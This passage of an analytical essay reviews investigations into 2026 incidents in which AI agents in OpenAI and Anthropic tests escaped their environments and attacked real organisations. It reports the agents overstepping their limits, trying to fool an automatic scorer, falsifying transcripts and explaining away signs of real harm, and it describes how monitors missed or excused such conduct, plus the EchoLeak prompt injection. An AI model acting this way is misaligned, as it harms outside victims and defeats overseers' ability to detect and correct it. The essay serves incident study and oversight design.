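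Legal risk may explain some of the silence. Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena earlier that week. A lawyer would be reluctant to publish an engineer's reasons for letting a test continue, but another AI company trying to avoid the same mistake would need those reasons most.

A month later, journalists described an earlier decision that doesn't appear in the report. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated *New York Times* story, two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no further protections followed.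 The *Times* saw the messages, but readers have only its summary. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

If the story is accurate, the review should treat the missing monitors as a risk that executives had heard about and accepted, rather than an oversight. This is also the earliest decision point, and the only one where the people deciding clearly had the authority to change how every test ran. A decision record with an entry for dissent would have preserved the warning and the reply, and OpenAI's investigators would have found it hard to leave them out.

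### Would the present monitoring have warned them?

OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote down exactly what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may do much worse on attacks it has not studied.

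OpenAI later tested the claim directly by replaying the recorded activity with the new safeguards in place. An alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is better evidence than the original statement, but it has the same weakness because it used the incident that OpenAI had learned from.

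The timing also needs an explanation. OpenAI's table of events shows agents first extracting confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Thirty hours earlier was late on 9 July, but agents had first got back online just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the break-in. Either "more than 30 hours" was a loose way of describing more than 70, the system missed the first access, or OpenAI didn't count that access as an escape. A replay of late May would be more interesting, because an alert then might have prevented the whole sequence.

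A live case is more persuasive because OpenAI couldn't have fitted the monitor to an event that hadn't happened yet. When a model in training got online in September, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is impressive, but it is one success, and a company learns about the escapes its monitor catches much sooner than the ones it misses.

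A convincing test would use escapes that the monitor's designers had never seen. Outsiders could stage them, or OpenAI could borrow records from another developer. Testers should lock the monitor's settings beforehand and replay the activity in its original order and at its original speed. Speed matters because the live system doesn't check everything continuously. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system reviews models in advanced training at the end of each turn and whenever they summarise their work, and the company was still moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

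The test should also include plenty of innocent activity, particularly legitimate hacking exercises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI ran 10,000 tests a day and one involved an escape. A monitor that caught 95% of escapes and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of other runs would produce about 50 false alarms a day, and fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. Staff who had cleared dozens of false alarms might not check the next alert carefully.

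Even a perfect score on 20 staged escapes would prove little, for the same reason that a clean record over 20 releases proves little. The staff on duty shouldn't know that an escape is staged, and the final measurement should be the time until somebody stops the run. An alert alone would not have been enough in July, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

### The promised changes

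OpenAI says it will add rules for misbehaving models to its existing incident plan. The main ones are these:

- Severity levels will determine which behaviour staff must escalate and how they must respond. Examples include trying to get past a security boundary and coordinating with other agents without permission.
- The plan will specify which teams must take part in a response.
- It will also set decision rights, which means saying who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.
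- The most severe alerts will page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- The company is working on ways to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI also now requires monitoring of models' reasoning, the safeguard that was missing in July. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning training and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

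These changes match the decision points well. The severity levels should cover what the team saw in May, and a named person would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. The 30-minute rule is the best of them because it makes stopping the default. On 27 June, staff could let the test run because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, whereas under the new rule they would have to show that the alert was false to keep it running.

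The staff in June knew that the activity was real, and they had an innocent-sounding explanation for it. Someone in the same position could call the alert a false positive because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. OpenAI should therefore define a false alarm as one in which the agent stayed within its permitted limits, whatever the purpose of the test. Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for an unnecessary pause, or they will find reasons to clear alerts in 29 minutes.

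The plan is weakest on the last step of a review. OpenAI describes some changes as finished and others as under way, but gives no owner or completion date for them. An outsider checking in six months whether the company had kept its promises wouldn't know which were due.

OpenAI said in August that it was separately continuing to review how it responds to such incidents, including the practices that shaped its response before the attack. That review should be able to answer the questions about late May, 27 June and 7 July. OpenAI has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of other worrying behaviour, and a November statement on managing risk, with a section on incident response and disclosure. But it doesn't appear to have published the review's findings. It may have finished the review and kept it private, in which case its staff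 may know why the tests continued in June, but other developers still don't.

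## Searching past records and finding causes when a model took the actions

OpenAI began its review after Hugging Face announced an attack. Anthropic had no known victim or alarm to start from. It searched its own records because OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 made it ask whether its own models had done anything similar.

### Anthropic's search

Staff began on 23 July by reviewing stored transcripts of hacking tests. That day they found runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and they stopped all such tests. By the next day they had found three incidents in which a model that should have been attacking a made-up target got into a real organisation's systems through an internet connection left open by mistake.

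On 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Three days later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had covered 141,006 runs. Six were involved in the incidents, and four of those six hit the same organisation.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office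 added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The delay was longer than it first appeared because the July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had relied on AI agents for that search so it could publish quickly. Staff found the gap in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing its own inquiry. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

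Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July, including records from training and from many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported on 9 September that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The search may also have found milder cases, which a company should count too, because near misses show where the next incident may come from.

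### Two ways to miss an incident

A search can miss an incident because nobody searched the records that contain it, as with the January incident. The contractor platforms that Anthropic left out of its February risk report are another example, since staff won't search the logs of a system they have forgotten exists.

Sometimes another organisation has the records. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported an incident from its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had given it internet access on purpose. This incident isn't one of the four, and Anthropic might never have learned of it if AISI had not reported it. A developer that wants a complete list of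 incidents has to ask its outside testers to search their records too.

A person or program may also read the right record and not recognise the incident. Anthropic tested this on the three July incidents with one of its regular monitors, a Claude model that checks transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

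Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on another incident, which involved an unreleased research model. The monitor flagged that incident only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. The sensible response is to check every transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without it. This would roughly double the cost of the second stage, but either version alone would have missed one of the three incidents.

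People make the same kind of error. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. The wide search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that did damage only inside Anthropic's network.

### Estimating how many remain

Reading a random sample of the leftover transcripts gives only a loose upper limit on how many incidents a search like this missed. If staff read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained an incident, which would still allow for about 470,000 incidents.

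Planted test cases are more useful. Someone outside the search team writes realistic transcripts of invented incidents, hides them among the real transcripts, and counts how many the team finds. If the team finds 40 of 50 planted incidents, the search catches about 80% of such cases. If it also found four real incidents, the best estimate of the true number is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

This works only if the planted cases resemble the unknown ones. They should include some in which the model sounds innocent, since such cases misled Anthropic's monitor. The person planting them should also hide them everywhere the company stores transcripts, not just among the transcripts the team has collected. Otherwise the exercise won't reveal that the team's collection is incomplete.

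The wide search found all four known incidents again, but this is limited evidence that it catches most incidents. A search that catches only 70% of incidents would find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic's staff also knew what those four looked like when they designed the search.

Another method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a researcher catches some, marks them and puts them back, then sees how many of the next catch have marks. For incidents, a company needs two separate searches. Let n₁ be the number of incidents in the first search, n₂ the number in the second, and m the number that appear in both. The estimated total is

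N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If the second search finds a share m/n₁ of the incidents the first search found, it has probably found about the same share of all incidents. Dividing n₂ by that share gives an estimate of the total.

Suppose one team finds 12 incidents by reading transcripts and another finds 10 by examining network traffic, with six on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different incidents between them, so about four remain unfound.

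The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that one team's finding an incident doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. This assumption often fails because some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 incidents, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the ten hard ones. On average, each team finds ten incidents and both teams find the same 8.2, so the formula gives an estimated total of about 12. The teams have found nearly 12 between them, so they will conclude that almost none are left, when they have missed about eight.

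The formula does not give a usable estimate from Anthropic's figures. The July scan found three incidents, the wide one found four, and three were in both, so N ≈ 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean the searches missed nothing. But Anthropic widened the search because of what it had already found, and staff knew about all four incidents beforehand. Both searches also relied on AI for much of the work, so both could easily misread the same transcript. And the July scan could not have found the January incident, because it didn't cover that set of transcripts.

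A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the model's own words, such as network records of every outside connection. Complaints from victims would also be independent, but they wouldn't have helped here. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three organisations in the July report had detected the intrusion before Anthropic tried to notify them. With no overlap between the lists, m is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

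### Causes and the records that reveal them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for explaining an incident once a company has found it. The framework is based on how safety investigators in fields like aviation trace a chain of causes. It sorts the causes into three groups and lists the records an investigator needs for each. The last column of the table applies the framework to Anthropic's incidents.

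| Cause | What it covers | Main records needed | Examples from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System factors** | How developers built the agent: training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software connecting the model to its tools | Training documents, logs of changes, settings and the exact version | Training choices; in January, a command for abandoning the task that didn't work |
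| **Contextual factors** | The task, the tools and the information the agent encounters | Users' instructions, web pages and other outside material, and each tool's permissions and errors | An open internet connection, instructions denying that it existed, and no list of permitted targets |
| **Cognitive errors** | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its actions and their times | Models explained away signs that a target was real, or assumed they had permission to attack it |

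The three groups overlap, but separating them is useful because each suggests a different remedy. Ezell and colleagues don't want investigators to spend their time arguing about labels. They also say that "cognitive error" describes a flaw in what an agent does and doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

The main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot give away confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public accounts show that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the underlying model mistook the instructions for a legitimate request or identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the model's reasoning and the full activity log to tell these two problems apart.

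Investigators can't examine logs that a company has deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if someone opens an investigation or the agent is doing something risky. They noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. It evidently keeps test records for longer. With a 30-day limit on those records, it would have had no trace of the January incident by August.

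Ezell and colleagues' framework has no heading for supervision or for the organisation as a whole, although they say incidents can begin with organisational practices. The aviation scheme they cite has separate levels for both. The gap is important for reviews of this kind because an investigator could fill in all three rows and never ask who approved a test without live monitoring. Companies that use the framework should add a row for their own staff's decisions.

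### Questioning a model about what it did

Investigators can rerun a model hundreds of times from the moment before a bad decision, with one fact changed, and see what it does, which they could never do with an engineer. Anthropic combined such experiments with several other methods, mainly to find out whether its models had really mistaken the internet for a simulation.

Researchers started with the reasoning that the models wrote between actions. Mythos 5 described what it was seeing as part of a simulation 72% of the time, didn't address whether it was real 27% of the time, and clearly identified a result as a sign of the real internet only about 1% of the time. This suggests that the model made an honest mistake, but the written reasoning can't confirm it because models don't write down everything that influences them.

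The researchers therefore showed the same results, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't seen the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently while working on the task. The research model had a similar but smaller gap. While it was debating whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of its evidence as showing that it was, while a fresh copy counted 66%.

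Researchers also stopped transcripts partway through and inserted a question. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Later in the run, the figure fell to almost zero. Its answers acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when researchers said the reply was private, and 13% of the time otherwise. In some cases, the model acknowledged a small chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the acknowledgment 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

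These answers depend heavily on wording. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, the model involved in another of the incidents, whether it had permission to attack its target, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had none. The model may have worked out the truth when pressed, or it may have given the answer the question seemed to suggest.

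Rerunning an edited transcript avoids this problem, because researchers can measure what the model does. They took Mythos 5 back to the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it went ahead stayed about the same, at roughly 45%. If a false belief had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have reduced this share more.

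Telling Mythos 5 bluntly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were off limits worked 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. This matters for test design because instructions at the start of a run lasting many hours may have little effect by the end.

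Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Given more proof that the company was real, it still interacted with the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before, so telling it that the internet was real would have been the wrong remedy. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

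In the reruns, another Claude model simulated the computers that the model was attacking, and it can't have done so perfectly. The reruns also start in the middle, so the model's context includes its earlier bad behaviour, which may encourage more.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to show what the numbers inside a model represent. One of them converts those numbers into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, this tool produced a description suggesting that they were real. In about 4% of 2,430 follow-up answers, it repeatedly described the model as constructing an excuse. However, the tool's descriptions can be made up, and a model writing an argument for continuing will naturally produce internal signals related to that argument. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, which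 seems right.

Finally, researchers built simulated versions of the incidents to see how often each model misbehaved from a fresh start. In a simulation of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary tests are probably lower. A more serious limitation is that in every harmful run, the model had concluded, correctly in this case, that its surroundings were fake in some way.

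The results also vary greatly with the setup. In Anthropic's September tests of whether models would try to leave a closed environment during ordinary programming work, Mythos 5.1 never did. In a later set of more than 1,800 scenarios, it used files or login details from outside the environment 21% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5 did so 39% of the time and the new Mythos 5.2 only 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier models that it was in a test, so its low rate is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

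Other AI models graded most of these results, and staff couldn't check every grade. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between two versions of an experiment than in any single percentage. It also says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is strange, because the edited reruns in this investigation did the most to overturn what the models had written about themselves.

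### How Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic published three explanations of the July incidents in six weeks:

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| **30 July** | The incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated |
| **31 August** | Security had failed, but so had the models, which apparently interpreted evidence to suit themselves and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task |
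| **9 September** | The models' behaviour was seriously misaligned, meaning that it went against what their developers wanted. Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed" |

Later reruns also made one encouraging result less certain. In July, Anthropic emphasised that only the newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped after identifying its target as real, a point Fortune repeated. The company was cautious about drawing conclusions from three cases but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When researchers later replayed that moment in the research model's run, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

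Anthropic points out that a model with a low chance of stopping at any one moment might still stop eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. But if the same reasoning leads it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic's first report, in July, already contained some of the contrary evidence, though it would be unfair to blame the company for not yet having done experiments that took until September. All four Opus 4.7 runs had continued after the model recognised that its target was real, which a belief that everything was simulated can't explain. Mythos 5 had written early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and then talked itself out of the concern. Anthropic reported both facts but still chose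 the milder explanation, which was also more comfortable for a company that sells these models.

Publishing within a week was still the right decision. It let the affected organisations respond and gave other developers a reason to search their own records. The company could have reported the events just as quickly and said that it didn't yet know why the models acted as they did.

The September account may need revising too. *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an Italian news report from TecnoAndroid, says that Mythos 5's rate of attacks didn't fall when AISI's experts told it explicitly that a real person was on the receiving end. In Anthropic's reruns, plainly telling the model that a system was real mostly stopped it. The two groups studied different incidents and may have worded their warnings differently, but developers shouldn't assume that a clear warning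 will be enough.

### No single root cause

Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the behaviour and found no single root cause. Mild forms of self-serving reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of the training episodes it examined. They didn't become more common as training went on, which they probably would have if training had been rewarding them. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

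Cheating during training is another possible cause. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks in which it could get a high score by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models ever did. This is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to such attacks, but it isn't evidence that cheating caused Anthropic's incidents, because the researchers gave their model far more practice at cheating than an ordinary model would get.

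The most revealing discovery was that Anthropic had chosen to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without some early exercises that teach a model to accept failure when it can't finish a task legitimately. Anthropic had also trained a version with the exercises, but staff worried that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

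The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake caused by imperfect information. In a later experiment, researchers continued training from a halfway point with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Given what staff knew at the time, the decision looks defensible but not careful. They had little evidence that the exercises helped and some weak evidence that the exercises did harm. But they hadn't been measuring biased reasoning closely, so they couldn't learn much about it from the small difference in test scores. They could have run the comparison they ran later, or at least recorded that they were giving up a possible safety benefit for convenience. Anthropic has said it won't accept this kind of compromise as it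 trains more powerful models.

Although the four incidents had no single root cause, Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed off. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented some of them, and live monitoring could have ended them sooner. Accidents often have several causes, and a company can fix the easy ones without first determining what the model believed.

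Anthropic has explained much less about those easy ones. It attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but doesn't explain what each company thought the other had agreed to, who should have checked the connection before the tests began, or why nobody did so between January and July. The September report includes hundreds of answers from the models about why they acted as they did, but no such answers from the people who set up the tests. Anthropic says it is following a blameless approach and treating the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. That is generous to Irregular, but a blameless review should still explain how the misunderstanding arose.

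## Outside investigators: access, independence and the right to publish

OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart of its tests on 7 July, and Anthropic hasn't explained how its misunderstanding with Irregular arose. Outsiders could ask the staff involved, but without legal powers they see only what the company agrees to show them, and they may need its permission to publish what they learn. METR worked inside both companies in 2026 on roughly these terms.

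### What METR wants investigators to find out

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a plan for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of misbehaving agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

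An investigation should first establish what happened:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were on?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people, or collude with one another?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

Investigators should then look for causes, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They should also ask whether the company's planned fixes would reliably deal with it.

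METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers, which could show how often similar things happened during training. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

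METR asks for training data and ablations, which go beyond the records Ezell and colleagues listed and are the most likely to show where a behaviour came from. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

These questions are mainly about models, so the staff interviews need their own list of questions.

### Two agreements

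Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack and described their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents come from Anthropic, which announced the agreement on 9 September.

| | **OpenAI** | **Anthropic** |
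|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Six days on site, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August | Eight weeks, which the two sides can agree to extend |
| **Period covered** | 26 June to 13 July, with virtually all transcripts from 7 July or later | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| **Questions** | Seven, on what the agents did and why. Causes in training, safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope | Covers all four incidents; no list of questions in the announcement |
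| **Records** | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. The team could request more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems | "Wide-ranging access", including transcripts |
| **Running the main model** | No. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either | Not in Anthropic's summary of the terms |
| **Staff** | The team spoke to nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
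| **Redaction** | OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The team could describe its terms and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important | Not in Anthropic's summary of the terms |
| **Report** | 26 August | None found by mid-November |

Anthropic's terms are better wherever they can be compared, and it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. However, a company's description of what it will allow is weaker evidence than an investigator's account of what it was allowed. Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November, but METR may have started later or extended the work, and there is no sign yet of a report. The most important missing term is who can decide what the report leaves out.

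According to the full report, OpenAI set the start of the period covered at 26 June, not 7 July, so the period included the alert that staff dismissed on 27 June. Press accounts and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood researcher's own summary, gave the period as 7–13 July. The earlier start made little practical difference, because the team had almost no transcripts from June and none of its seven questions was about how staff had responded.

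Six of the questions resembled ones in METR's July plan. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It probably had, because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The question was useful, but its answer also shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI's model. The agreement left out three questions from METR's plan that could have been more damaging: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how training had produced it.

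OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The team then had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but declined to attack anyone. After the investigators pointed out gaps in two drafts, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was an agent's name.

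They also checked whether the larger collection was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any outside investigator who depends on a company for records could do a similar check if the company supplies two sets of records that should match.

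### Using a model to read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were extremely long. If each contained a million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), that would be roughly 750,000 words per transcript. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators also struggled to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart for an early draft. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes, some only after a while, and expect that they missed others.

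The summaries also tended to excuse misconduct. According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it replied that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent proposing it knew, the project's owner might have too.

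GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running it. The investigators found no specific sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The finding most vulnerable to this problem is a reassuring one: Greenblatt wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that the team had searched the records for this. If the readers were inclined to see deception as innocent, the search would have found too little of it. The investigators also worried that the summaries exaggerated how skilfully the agents worked together, so the bias could have made the incident look more impressive than it was.

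Results also depended on what the model was told to look for. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. Readers need to know the criteria to interpret either figure, so investigators should publish the instructions they gave the model with their results.

Giving the model different instructions helped somewhat, according to METR. Investigators could also have a model from another developer read the same transcripts, and have people read a small random sample before seeing any summary. They could plant test cases, as they would to test a look-back search, to measure how often the model describes a deception as innocent. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in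 six days.

### Was the OpenAI inquiry independent?

Critics say the inquiry would not count as independent in any other industry. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the records and could delete non-public information from the report. Unlike a government accident agency, the investigators also needed OpenAI's goodwill if they wanted to be invited back after the next incident.

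METR's investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and they say this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, but they stand by their substantive claims. They were honest to disclose this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

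METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it did use GPT-5.6 Sol for free. This is a smaller concern than payment would be, because the free use supported the analysis and didn't enrich anyone. It still let OpenAI control how much analysis the team could do. OpenAI was generous, raising the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

The best defence of the inquiry is that it told the public things that OpenAI hadn't:

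- **The motive.** The Decoder summarised OpenAI's July account as saying that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Guarding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive.
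- **The instructions.** Forlini had complained that OpenAI's August report left out the prompt. The investigators didn't publish it in full either, but they reported that it clearly restricted agents to one intended method of attack and warned that other methods would fail. That isn't the same as an order to stay off the internet, but the agents had been given a limit and discussed at length how to get around it.
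- **The agents' own words.** As well as messages like those in OpenAI's blog post, the investigators published passages of the agents' reasoning, which show that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications they saw were obvious small tests, but anyone who relies on transcripts to understand an incident needs to know that agents can alter them. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the investigation, so outsiders can't always tell who discovered a fact first. The investigators didn't see that report before it came out and weren't asked to confirm its claims.

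These discoveries justify giving outsiders access even on restrictive terms, but they all concern what the models did. The agreement excluded the critics' main questions about OpenAI's conduct from the inquiry. It was closer to an invited review than an independent investigation.

METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to the investigators' conclusions. The scope also limits this assurance, because the investigators had agreed not to draw conclusions about training. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used, and an inquiry into the causes would have needed that context.

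### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR had far more access for a separate study at Anthropic, which wasn't about an incident. The study tested a claim about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, on which some of the company's safety commitments depend. Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for this speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic must both observe or expect its capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and find that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study.

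Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold.

METR worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October, and it appeared on 5 November. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items as too sensitive.

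METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

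METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing power. Its best guess, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that about 80% of it comes from using AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. People answered with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

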